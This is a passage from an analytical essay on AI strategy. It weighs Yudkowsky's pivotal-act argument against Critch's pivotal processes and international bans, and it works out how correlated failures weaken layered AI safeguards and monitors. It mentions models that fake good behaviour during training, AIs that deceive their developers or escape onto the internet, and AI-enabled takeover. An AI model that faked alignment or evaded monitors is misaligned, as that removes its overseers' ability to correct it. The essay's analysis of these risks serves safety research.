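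The typical student listed about 11 ideas, two or three of which scored above 45. The pooled list contained 25 such ideas. Almost two thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Only 7% thought of the top-rated idea, improving the trolley and bus services.

The researchers then offered one group up to a dollar for each good idea and another group 50 cents for each idea of any kind. The students paid for quality did about as well as an unpaid group, and those paid for quantity did slightly better. Asked how many good ideas they had missed, the students typically said about three, when the true number was over 20. Gettys compares missing ideas without noticing to having high blood pressure, which the patient does not feel. His explanation is that people estimate how many ideas are left by searching their memories, the same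 search that has just failed to find them.

Lists of explanations had similar gaps. When people tried to diagnose car faults, each person named about 19% of the logically possible causes. They were also far too sure of the causes they named. If all their probability estimates had been correct, the causes on the pooled list would have had a total probability of 504%. Expert mechanics named almost exactly as many causes as the other participants.

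Counting how many of the 25 good ideas a student missed overstates the loss, because a committee can carry out only a few of them and a student with three good ideas can already improve the parking. The loss depends on how much better the best missing idea is than the best idea on the student's own list. The top-rated parking idea scored 100 and the multi-storey car park scored 77.5, so the gap was moderate for most students.

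Gettys acknowledged that nearly all this evidence came from one laboratory and that the studies of plans had used only two problems, the other being how a penniless Canadian friend could find somewhere to live. He invited sceptics to repeat the work. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, a report from the same laboratory, cites a 1980 study by Pitz, Sachs and Heerboth as showing the same thing.

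His group also found an exception. Graduate students in psychology did extremely well when they listed ways for their own department to attract good students. To test whether this was because they knew the department, the researchers gave them the Canadian friend problem, on which they had no special knowledge. They did just as well. On average they thought of 5.0 of the six main kinds of solution, against 3.2 for undergraduates, and only four undergraduates beat the worst graduate student. The graduate students also scored nearly twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects such as coat hangers. Gettys concluded that the ability this test measures, called divergent thinking, probably explained the difference.

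### From parking to AI strategy

People who work on AI strategy probably resemble the graduate students more than the undergraduates. Many are very able, some have worked on the problem for years, and they can read one another's ideas. The parking experiment therefore doesn't show that they have missed nine tenths of the good options.

However, reading one another's ideas can also steer people toward similar ones. In another of the Oklahoma experiments, people had to guess what kind of place has unusual smells, opens only in business hours and has visitors who mostly stay briefly. People who were first given the suggestion of a bakery tended to add places such as restaurants and flower shops, while those first given a dump tended to add chemical plants and public toilets. The suggestion had the most influence when it pointed to an interpretation that few people would have reached on their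 own. Newcomers to AI strategy usually start with suggestions of this kind, because they read the well-known proposals before they try to think of any.

Stories can also narrow a search. The researchers asked people to write a story in which a young man inherits a car dealership and it succeeds or fails, because of either his character or the economy. In later stories about the dealership, the same people kept returning to the causes they had used in the first. Someone who has written a detailed account of how AI development ends in disaster may likewise keep looking for policies that would interrupt that particular sequence of events.

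The parking problem also differs from AI strategy in a way that would remain whoever the participants were. It had many good solutions, because many separate measures each help a little, whereas the danger that proponents of drastic options describe may have none. The experiments show how easily people miss good options that exist, so they are evidence about m, the chance that a search misses such an option, but not about q, the chance that there was one to find.

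The fault-tree result applies more directly. A reader of an argument by elimination is much like a student shown a pruned tree, because someone else chose the entries and the reader must judge how much is missing. A reader who gives "something not on this list" a small probability because nothing comes to mind is probably giving it too little. Nobody can calculate the size of the error, because nobody has a full tree of AI policies to compare with.

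### Fabricated options

A list can also contain options that do not exist. The essayist Duncan Sabien introduced the term "fabricated option" for an option that people weigh against others even though nobody could carry it out as they imagine it. One of his examples is a law against raising prices after a disaster. Lawmakers see toilet paper on sale at $100 a roll and picture a choice between expensive goods and goods at normal prices. But getting goods to the area now costs more, so if the law holds prices down, sellers may stay away and the shops will be empty. Sabien accepts that some versions of these laws do a little good. Critics of the example add that shortages often come from panic buying, which purchase limits can prevent, just as withdrawal limits can stop a bank run.

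A fabricated option seems real to the person who imagines it because she has not filled in the details that make it impossible. Someone can easily imagine a liquid that behaves exactly like water but is a different chemical. A chemist who tried to match water's density, boiling point and power to dissolve salt would find that no other molecule fits.

Some fabricated options come from a sensible way of solving problems that was left unfinished. When a planner can't satisfy every constraint at once, she can drop one, solve the easier problem and then look for a way to restore the constraint. Computer scientists call this relaxation. Suppose she wants every AI developer to stop at a certain level of capability. She first ignores the fact that some governments would refuse, which leaves a simple plan in which all the governments sign a treaty and inspectors visit the data centres. She then has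 to work out what might change the minds of the governments that would refuse, such as trade concessions, threats or better evidence of the danger. If she finds something that would work, she has a real plan. If she finds nothing, or forgets to look, the treaty is a fabricated option, because it still assumes that every government would sign.

Dropping a constraint never makes the best available plan worse, because every plan that met all the constraints is still allowed. A plan that ignores a constraint therefore has an unfair advantage over plans that meet them all. Suppose a treaty would give a 60% chance of survival if every major power joined and 5% otherwise, and the chance that they all join is 10%. Pursuing the treaty then gives a 10.5% chance of survival (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5%). Someone who lists it at 60% ignores the chance that some powers won't join, and will think every other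 option poor.

Sabien thinks people reach for fabricated options when they are about to be forced into an unpleasant choice. Proponents of drastic AI measures can fairly suspect this of a critic who says AI companies could simply agree to be careful. But their own option may be fabricated too. They can just as easily imagine a halt that nobody cheats on, or a surveillance system that no government abuses, and compare it with regulation as real legislatures would write it.

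Asking who would act, with what means and by when can show whether a proposed option is real. By this test, world government on the 1946 timetable was probably a fabricated option because it required Soviet consent, while deterrence was a real one because each country could build its weapons alone.

The law against raising prices passes the test because a legislature could enact it tomorrow, but its supporters are wrong about what would happen next. So one should also ask how everyone affected would respond. For an AI policy, this includes companies that might move abroad and governments that might start secret projects.

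Applying these questions too strictly would eliminate good ideas that need time. Nobody in 1946 could have given a schedule for building missile submarines. An idea that nobody can carry out yet is not an option, but it may be worth funding, and the chance that it will become an option belongs in the catch-all. "No government would agree to that" is a forecast about people who can change their minds, so it should lower an option's probability of success, but usually not to zero.

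### Methods that lengthen the list

Gettys and his colleagues measured several ways of getting people to produce better lists:

| Method | Result | Result for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a general strategy | 3.4 more ideas | 1.3 after specific examples |
| Brief training in how to analyse a shortage | 1.5 new kinds of solution | 0.7 without training |
| Pooling the lists of four people who worked alone | 54% chance that the list includes the right answer | 43% for four people working together, 34% for one person |

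The researchers made their suggestions just after people had said they could think of nothing else. When the suggestion was general, in effect to get more parking without building any, people thought of ideas such as painting the lines closer together. People who were given that idea as an example mostly produced small variations on it. A planner could likewise base general prompts on the things that a developer of dangerous AI needs. "Keep chips away from developers who refuse inspection" is general enough to suggest several policies, whereas the text of an existing bill will mostly suggest amendments.

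The benefit of training is less certain. People who had only memorised their earlier ideas found 1.0 new kinds of solution, and the difference between them and the trained group could have been due to chance. The trained group did produce more ideas of the kinds others neglected, such as reducing the number of people who need to park. Leaving the problem for a week helped a little, but most of the new ideas were variations on old ones.

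The figures for pooling come from a task in which people saw which courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. A perfect list would have had a 91% chance of including the student's actual major. Four people working together did worse than four working separately because of the social effects of being in a group. On the parking problem, pairs who talked did no better than one person alone. Pairs who exchanged ideas through a computer, each person believing the other's ideas came from an experimental AI program, produced 41% more ideas than pairs whose separate lists were pooled. Most of the extra ideas were minor elaborations, and the quality score was only 7% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

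Asking many people helps most with ideas that few people have. If each person has a 7% chance of thinking of the best idea, as in the parking experiment, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of ten people will think of it is 52% (1 − 0.93^10). It takes 32 people to reach 90%. Gettys recommends choosing people who are good at divergent thinking, training them, and pooling lists that they write separately, though his group had not tested the three together.

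They did test a computer that stored the subjects many people had associated with each course and suggested those that fitted a particular student's record. With its help, the chance that a list included the right answer rose from 48% to 57% for students and from 51% to 60% for the university's curriculum advisers. The computer's suggestions already included nearly all the likely answers that people thought of, so the computer alone would have done as well as a person using it.

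Language models can suggest options on almost any subject, but they may make different people's lists more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, had people write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly, but those stories resembled one another more. Writing stories is very different from planning AI policy, and models have improved greatly since the study. If the same effect holds for policy options, ten strategists who consult the same model will each have a better list but gain less from pooling their lists. They can avoid some of this loss by writing their own lists before any of them consults a model.

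## The pivotal act argument

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 4 to 7 contain an argument by elimination, in which he imagines that one developer has learned to build an AI that could destroy the world and that others are close behind.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky writes in loose paragraphs, but his reasoning fits into seven steps:

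1. Two years after the leading developer can build an AI that could destroy the world, five others will be able to. The number then keeps growing, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods.
2. If nothing stops these developers, one of them will build such an AI without making it safe, and it will destroy the world.
3. If the strongest developers all hold back, weaker ones eventually catch up. Holding back therefore only delays the disaster, unless progress in computer hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth.
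4. If the leading developer builds only an AI too weak to be dangerous, the others carry on as before.
5. So while only one or a few developers have a powerful AI, they must use it to do something large enough to stop everyone else.
6. No AI that is safe merely because it is weak could do this, and people cannot do it without AI.
7. So the AI that does it must be dangerously powerful, and its developers must first have aligned it, meaning that they have made it do what they intend.

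His usual example of a large enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train most AI models. He says he does not advocate this. He uses it as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, and tests any proposal for aligning AI by asking whether it would work on a system that powerful. He also admits that the choice was partly tactical. People won't politely discuss in public any of the pivotal acts he knows of, so he picked one that he could truthfully say he does not advocate.

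On this reading, the argument is about how hard the alignment problem is. It is less clear whether Yudkowsky also wants developers to plan pivotal acts. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) quotes the passage about burning GPUs and says he is not sure, though he thinks people could certainly read it as a recommendation.

If the first four steps are right, something has to stop every other developer, and go on stopping them until somebody knows how to build safe AI. It does not follow that a single act has to do this, or that an AI developer has to be the one who acts. Eight members of the alignment team at the AI company DeepMind made much the same complaint when they rated Yudkowsky's points one by one in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The need for a pivotal act was among the claims they disagreed with most. They accepted that the period of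 acute danger has to end, but not that a small group has to end it in one sudden move. One of them thought that a strategy people could follow, at human speed, would probably be enough. (DeepMind is one of the companies that somebody else's pivotal act would stop, so its staff are not neutral judges.)

### Whether a weak pivotal act could exist

The argument would fail if an AI too weak to threaten anyone could do something that would prevent any other AI from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal weak act". He observes that nobody in his community has been able to name one, and adds in point 11 that people have looked. His explanation is that "nothing like that exists".

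The failed search cannot support such a strong conclusion by itself. Suppose someone initially gives a 30% chance that a weak pivotal act exists, and thinks the search had an even chance of missing it if it does. By the formula for failed searches, her probability should fall to 18%. To reach 1%, she would have to believe the search had about a 98% chance of finding such an act if there was one.

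The failure to find a weak pivotal act is less convincing evidence that none exists if the few people who looked shared the same assumptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* in 2024. A reader who commented on it guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar backgrounds. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. The comment is about alignment, but many of the same people probably searched for weak pivotal acts. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano discusses a similar case. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it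 down, but Christiano does not think this is much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

Yudkowsky himself thinks that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. He writes that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compares the ideas in it to a very simple mathematical function that greatly improved neural networks but became popular only after researchers had used a more complicated one for decades. So he believes that good solutions to alignment exist and that nobody has found them. If he denies that the same could be true of weak pivotal acts, he needs a reason other than that people have looked for one and failed.

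Yudkowsky has a general reason to think that no weak pivotal act exists. The other developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. If people could stop them without AI, they could do it today. Since they can't, they need an AI to do something they could not have worked out themselves, against determined opposition. An AI that can do this is not weak, so weakness cannot be what makes it safe. This reason applies to every weak act, including those nobody has thought of, so a sound version of it would justify Yudkowsky's confidence however poor the search had been.

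The argument still has gaps, because an AI can do something that no person can do and be harmless. Yudkowsky mentions AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people could, and nobody worries that it will take over the world. He could reply that predicting proteins does not stop anyone from building AI, and that overcoming people who fight back takes broad abilities. This seems right for an attack on the world's chips, but it is less obvious for narrower jobs, such as searching satellite images for hidden data centres on behalf of governments that have already agreed to stop.

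The amount of power required also depends on how many people resist. A commenter on Critch's first essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability would need no allies, and someone with unlimited political ability would need no advanced technology. The commenter thought neither case was plausible and that any realistic strategy would combine the two abilities. Yudkowsky assumes almost no political ability and concludes that technical ability must be enormous. Some DeepMind staff accepted that no weak pivotal act exists, one of them with a caveat about cooperation, while others thought narrow AI might help people cooperate.

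Much also depends on how complete the protection must be. One DeepMind researcher agreed with Yudkowsky only on the assumption that the act must prevent any other AGI from being created. Christiano rejects that standard. He thinks aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the danger without any single pivotal act, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up the resources and opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow.

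A calculation shows when each of them would be right. Suppose six developers each have an independent 50% chance of destroying the world. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5^6, or 98%. A measure that stops three of the six only reduces the risk to 88%. Yudkowsky has this kind of situation in mind, where stopping most developers achieves very little. Now suppose that a measure lets all six continue but cuts each one's chance of disaster to 5%, perhaps because they all adopted methods from safety research. The total risk falls to 26%. Points 4 to 7 do not settle whether alignment research can produce such methods, or whether careless developers would use them.

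### Critch's reply

Critch published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* in April 2022, before *AGI Ruin*, to answer a shorter version of the argument that he had heard from dozens of people. This version's first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully. The second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably cause extinction. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy all the other projects' hardware.

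Critch accepts both premises, except that he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". The original wording assumes that if the first group does not stop the others, nobody will, which is half of what the argument is supposed to prove.

Without that assumption, he sees another way to stop dangerous projects. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can demonstrate them to influential, neutral outsiders who had not believed them possible. These outsiders can then help put regulation in place, so the company does not have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

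He also argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other institutions would distrust a company with such a plan. Its staff would have to tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, and as the company grew they would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once the company had a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to act before its competitors could stop it. Those competitors would hear about the plan from former employees and fear for their property and even their safety, so they would take bigger risks to get to AGI first.

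Critch's point about intentions is a serious objection for anyone who thinks regulation has a fair chance of preventing disaster, but a minor one for people who think it has almost no chance. Suppose that regulation has a 10% chance, and that one company's intention to carry out a pivotal act would reduce this to 6% by frightening everyone else. If the act fails harmlessly, regulation still has its 6% chance. The intention then improves the overall odds only if the act has more than about a 4% chance of success, because 0.043 + 0.957 × 0.06 comes to 10%. But if regulation had only a 0.1% chance to begin with, an act with a 1% chance would be worth planning even if the plan reduced regulation's chance to zero. Both calculations favour the planner, because they ignore the possibility that a failed act could itself cause the disaster.

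Critch supports humanity developing ways to shut AI down by force in an emergency, such as disabling hardware if an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He opposes AI developers planning to build those means themselves, because the developers would be invading other people's property and relying on an AI that might be deceiving them.

In June he returned to the subject in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quotes and accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, but draws the opposite lesson. If one actor can change the world's course alone only by becoming dangerously powerful, people should not want one actor to do it. He proposes a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each bring about part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network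 of devices that would disable any hardware running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several governments and companies designed the parts and installed them in their own territories. He thinks the process would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because it would alarm fewer people, though he does not predict that it will succeed.

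### Replies to Critch

Scherlis, a reader of Critch's first essay, wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." He explained that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world like the present one, in which most organisations do not share their fears. Telling them that stopping AI is a job for the United Nations does not help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. Scherlis agreed with Critch about the downsides of advocating aggressive action by one company, but he thought the people Critch criticised were just much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions, not committing a fallacy.

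Scherlis is right that a pessimist can repair the argument just by adding the premise that nobody else will stop the dangerous projects. But the pessimist then has to defend that premise, and can no longer say that the conclusion follows from the dangers of AI alone.

Several people tried to defend the premise that governments will not agree to ban advanced AI by citing gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments have heard many proposals for regulating this work and have seen frightening results from it, yet there is no worldwide ban. The United States only paused federal funding for some of it between 2014 and 2017 and restricted it again in 2025. A ban on this research ought to be easier than a ban on advanced AI, because people already understand the danger of a plague and no large industry depends on making viruses more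 dangerous.

The example shows that demonstrations do not reliably lead to bans, but not that they never do. One reader thought that governments might react more strongly to an AI that could overthrow them. There are also some encouraging precedents. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about a proposed treaty, Aaron Scher mentions the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be normal. The warning is justified, because manufacturers found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the ban.

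Other readers of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. One reader thought acting alone would be far easier, even with all the problems Critch lists. The comparison is the right one to make, but the reader's conclusion is doubtful. If a company destroyed the world's AI chips, every government would regard it as an enemy, and countries would start rebuilding their factories. To make the act last, the company would have to withstand their armed forces and more or less govern the world.

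Christiano reaches a similar judgement. An AI company strong enough to restrict computers everywhere could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how forcefully governments would respond. Preferring this route to ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence about the details of politics, and Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify that confidence. But he agrees that stopping powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed, and says that the response to COVID lowered his confidence that people will rise to a new challenge.

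Critch's argument is weakest on what the alternatives are. He wrote that there are "many viable options" for regulating AI without leaving the work to one company, and a reader asked him to list them. When he offered the AI immune system as an example, Yudkowsky replied beneath *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote, adding that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. In effect, he was accusing Critch of offering a fabricated option. Another reader asked what a network in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

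These are good questions, and Critch's example does not answer them. To discuss who should build the immune system, he asked readers to assume it would work. But nobody in the exchange described a pivotal act in enough detail to assess it, either, and burning the world's GPUs would not stop people from making more. Each side compared a rough outline of its own option with a realistic account of the other's.

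### Missing, or ruled out in silence

*AGI Ruin* raises the possibility of regulation in a subordinate clause, although Critch writes as if the proponents of pivotal acts hadn't thought of it. Yudkowsky says that restraint only delays the disaster unless hardware and software progress stop everywhere, and only governments could make that happen. In points 4 to 7 he gives no reason to think they won't. His evidence about cooperation concerns companies, some of which had research leaders who openly scorned talk of AI safety. He does mock the idea of using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter, which, like Critch's proposal, relies on persuasion. But arguing with the public on social media is a much weaker measure than showing officials a dangerous capability.

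MIRI (2024) later gave the missing reason. Its leaders wrote that the difficulties of agreeing on and enforcing an international halt had seemed so obvious that, until recently, they had put much more hope in some solution that used aligned AI. So they had thought of a halt, but ruled it out without an argument because they assumed everyone could see why it would fail.

They may have been right about the politics of the time, but because they left this step out, a newcomer who reads points 4 to 7 can easily conclude that the case for pivotal acts rests only on facts about chips and algorithms. It also depends on a forecast about governments, and unless that forecast is written down, nobody can check it or say in advance what evidence would overturn it.

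Critch did raise a possibility that the forecast may have overlooked. Even if governments would not act on what they knew in 2022, they might act after seeing much more capable systems. He proposed changing what governments know, which AI developers were well placed to do.

### From a pivotal act to a ban

Something like Critch's demonstration soon took place, though nobody planned it as one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. MIRI reports that the public and policymakers then took the danger of extinction more seriously than its staff had expected. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk a global priority. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought doom was. These events support the first half of his mechanism, in which new capabilities alarm outsiders. They provide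 little evidence about the second half, in which alarmed outsiders bring in regulation strong enough to stop dangerous projects.

MIRI had changed its plans before. It was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In 2017 it started a new research programme, but in December 2020 its then director, Nate Soares, said the programme had "largely failed". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

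Within a year, Yudkowsky's TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models. An international agreement would impose the moratorium, and states would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. A critic pointed out that he was proposing attacks even on countries that had never signed, which goes beyond enforcing a treaty. Yudkowsky still supported force, but he now wanted governments to use it openly under an announced rule. That is much closer to what Critch had said he could accept than a company's secret plan would be.

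Yudkowsky's support for the moratorium is compatible with *AGI Ruin*, although his view of which options were realistic had changed. *AGI Ruin* said that restraint by powerful developers only delays the disaster, but it made an exception for a complete stop across the whole Earth, and the moratorium is an attempt to bring about something close to that. He could also consistently put more value on delay, because he had always said that people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited attempts. A ban provides the time but not the unlimited attempts. MIRI reports that he and Soares want people to use that time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can take up the problem later.

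MIRI gives two reasons for its own change. Its staff had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public reaction had made them more hopeful about politics. Either reason alone would have raised the ban in their ranking. They concede that policy work is "very unlikely to save us", but think every other plan they know of is even less likely to. This is a better argument than the one in points 4 to 7 because it only compares known plans, which leaves room for plans that nobody has thought of. Four months later, MIRI (2024) went back to ruling out alternatives in its communications strategy, where its leaders say that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of the most advanced AI development will prevent disaster, although they also call this the most viable path.

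The premises behind the pivotal act can also lead to a ban. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* starts from the claim that people are safe only if nobody can ever build an unaligned powerful AI. One aligned AI would not achieve this unless its owners used it to stop everyone else, and the leading companies do not appear to be planning that. The essay therefore rules out the pivotal act and recommends worldwide regulation of hardware and data. Yudkowsky reached the opposite conclusion by ruling out regulation instead. Each argument is only as strong as the forecast it relies on about what companies or governments will refuse to do.

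By 2025 the best-known people who had once hoped for a pivotal act were arguing for a shutdown. MIRI (2025) describes its main work as raising an alarm about the race to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year. If the book's title is true, a pivotal act is ruled out, because nobody could survive using the AI it requires. In The Decoder's report on the book, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* (2025), Yudkowsky compares the outcome to a rock falling off a cliff.

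In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) criticises MIRI's plan from around 2013 to build a safe AI powerful enough to alter the world. Dai first described this as a plan to take over the world to reduce the risk of extinction, and changed the wording after others objected. He suggests that the right conclusion may be, as it was twelve years earlier, to pause or slow AI development and use the time to work out what to do.

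In 2025 the pivotal act survives mainly in a version for governments, in which the United States races to control AI everywhere. Barnett and Scher considered this version and rejected it. Critch's objection that a private company has no right to carry out a pivotal act would not apply to it, but his warning about fear and racing would apply more strongly, because the frightened rivals would have nuclear weapons.

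Even among MIRI's supporters, the preference for a ban can be conditional. A commenter defending the institute's position under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wrote that if AI were easy to use for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, the priority would be to use it to prevent anyone else from destroying the world. In that case, the commenter would not accept any reduction in that plan's chance of success to make an agreement between the United States and the European Union to monitor large computing clusters more likely. On this view, the pivotal act is no longer the priority because nobody can yet direct a powerful AI safely, and convincing progress on alignment would make it the priority again.

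## What it takes to rule an option out

When MIRI's leaders dismissed an international halt, they were partly predicting what governments would do, but a reader could easily have thought they meant that a halt would not work.

People who say that an option fails may mean that it cannot work, that it probably will not work, that it is not enough alone, or that nobody will agree to it. These claims need different evidence, and only the first is enough by itself to rule the option out.

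### Four meanings of failure

The claim that an option cannot work means that no version of it would succeed, whoever tried it. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, the philosopher Lawford-Smith calls facts that exclude options this firmly "hard constraints". They include logic, the laws of nature and the absolute limit of a budget. Logic, for instance, prevents any government from giving every citizen more than the average income. Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act also excludes every version of the option, so one workable example would refute it.

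Showing that an option probably will not work requires estimating the chance that its best version would succeed, preferably from the record of similar measures. Even an option with a 5% chance of success may be the best available.

A measure is insufficient on its own if it would leave too much of the danger in place. Bostrom, who wants a general solution, finds measures against single technologies insufficient for this reason. Showing that a measure is insufficient requires estimating the remaining danger, but that estimate does not show how much the measure would add to other measures.

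The claim that nobody will agree to a measure is a forecast about decisions, so it needs evidence about the people who would have to agree, including what they want and what might change their minds. The measure might still work perfectly if they did agree.

An author can shift from one of these meanings to another without anyone noticing. Suppose she shows that chip export limits would not stop a determined state from smuggling in enough chips for one secret project, so the limits are not enough alone. Later she writes that export limits "fail", and she concludes that nothing short of global surveillance can work. To support that conclusion, she would have to show that no package containing export limits would be enough, but she never examined a package. The words "unworkable" and "unrealistic" make this shift easy, because people use both for plans that would fail and for plans that others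 would reject.

### The arithmetic of combined measures

Suppose three measures would each remove half the risk of a disaster. A planner who rejects anything that removes less than 80% would reject all three.

Imagine 100 futures that would end in disaster without any of the measures. If the measures fail independently, the first prevents 50 of the disasters, the second prevents 25 of the remaining 50, and the third prevents 12.5 of the last 25. The package then removes 87.5% of the risk and passes the planner's test. If the failures are fully correlated, all three measures prevent the same 50 disasters, and the package removes only 50% of the risk. A package can also remove more risk than it would if its measures failed independently. For example, if one measure prevents exactly the disasters that another misses, the two together remove all of the risk.

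Most real packages probably lie between full correlation and independence. Let c be the chance that some shared cause defeats all three measures at once, and f the chance that each one fails, independently, when that cause is absent. The share of the risk that remains is

> c + (1 − c) × f³

Each measure still fails half the time overall, so c + (1 − c) × f = 0.5. If c is 10%, f is about 44% and the package removes 82% of the risk. If c is 20%, the package removes 76% and fails the test. The package passes only if c is below about 13.5%, so the planner cannot tell whether it is good enough until she has looked for shared causes.

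Shared causes of failure matter even more when each measure is very reliable. If two barriers each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10,000 times. A shared cause that defeats both once in 1,000 times raises that figure to about 11 in 10,000. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, points out that a small common cause can account for most of the remaining risk. Engineers reduce this risk by building barriers that rely on different technologies, measurements or power supplies.

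### Which case AI safeguards resemble

AI developers increasingly rely on layers of safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

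*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes a start by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Shared weaknesses matter because ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were fully correlated. The three techniques that fit most easily into present training methods turned out to share almost all their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers; in the second, another AI rates them; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three might fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing it.

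Dung and Mai also found that debate and representation engineering have few weaknesses in common. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. The main weakness both share is that a model may behave differently in situations unlike its training. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice, and the whole comparison consists of judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory.

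Measurements of correlated failure come mostly from exam questions and computer programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. If this trend has continued, replacing one checker with a better one from another company adds less protection than it seems to.

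Separately written programs can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that when Nogueira and colleagues tried this with twelve AI models and 224 problems, a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independence would have given. If the planner's three measures achieved half the improvement expected under independence, they would remove about 69% of the risk, which is better than 50% but short of her 80%.

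Reliability matters as well as independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separates the benefit of combining programs from their overall reliability, because strong programs that fail together can still outperform weak ones whose failures are independent.

A majority vote is also a stricter test than most safeguards face, because it needs most of its members to be right, while a layered defence needs only one layer to hold. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when 15 models voted on legal questions, the majority was right 84.3% of the time. The best single model was right 90.5% of the time, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Developers could build a layered defence by pausing an AI whenever any one monitor objects, if they can tolerate the false alarms.

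Designers can also reduce correlation. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests. The improvement was often small, and on the test where it was largest, the diverse groups also left more questions unanswered.

Failures of current safeguards that train or question the same kind of model therefore seem closer to correlated than to independent, though this evidence is indirect. Technical checks, controls on chips and legal liability should share fewer weaknesses when combined, because they rely on different people and equipment. Some of these measures could still fail from a shared cause, since a sufficiently capable AI might defeat every technical check and a hostile government might repeal all the laws.

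### Politically feasible for whom, and by when

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* treats feasibility as a relation between agents, their actions and an outcome in a particular historical setting. On this view, the claim "a halt is infeasible" is incomplete until the speaker says who would bring the halt about, how, and by when.

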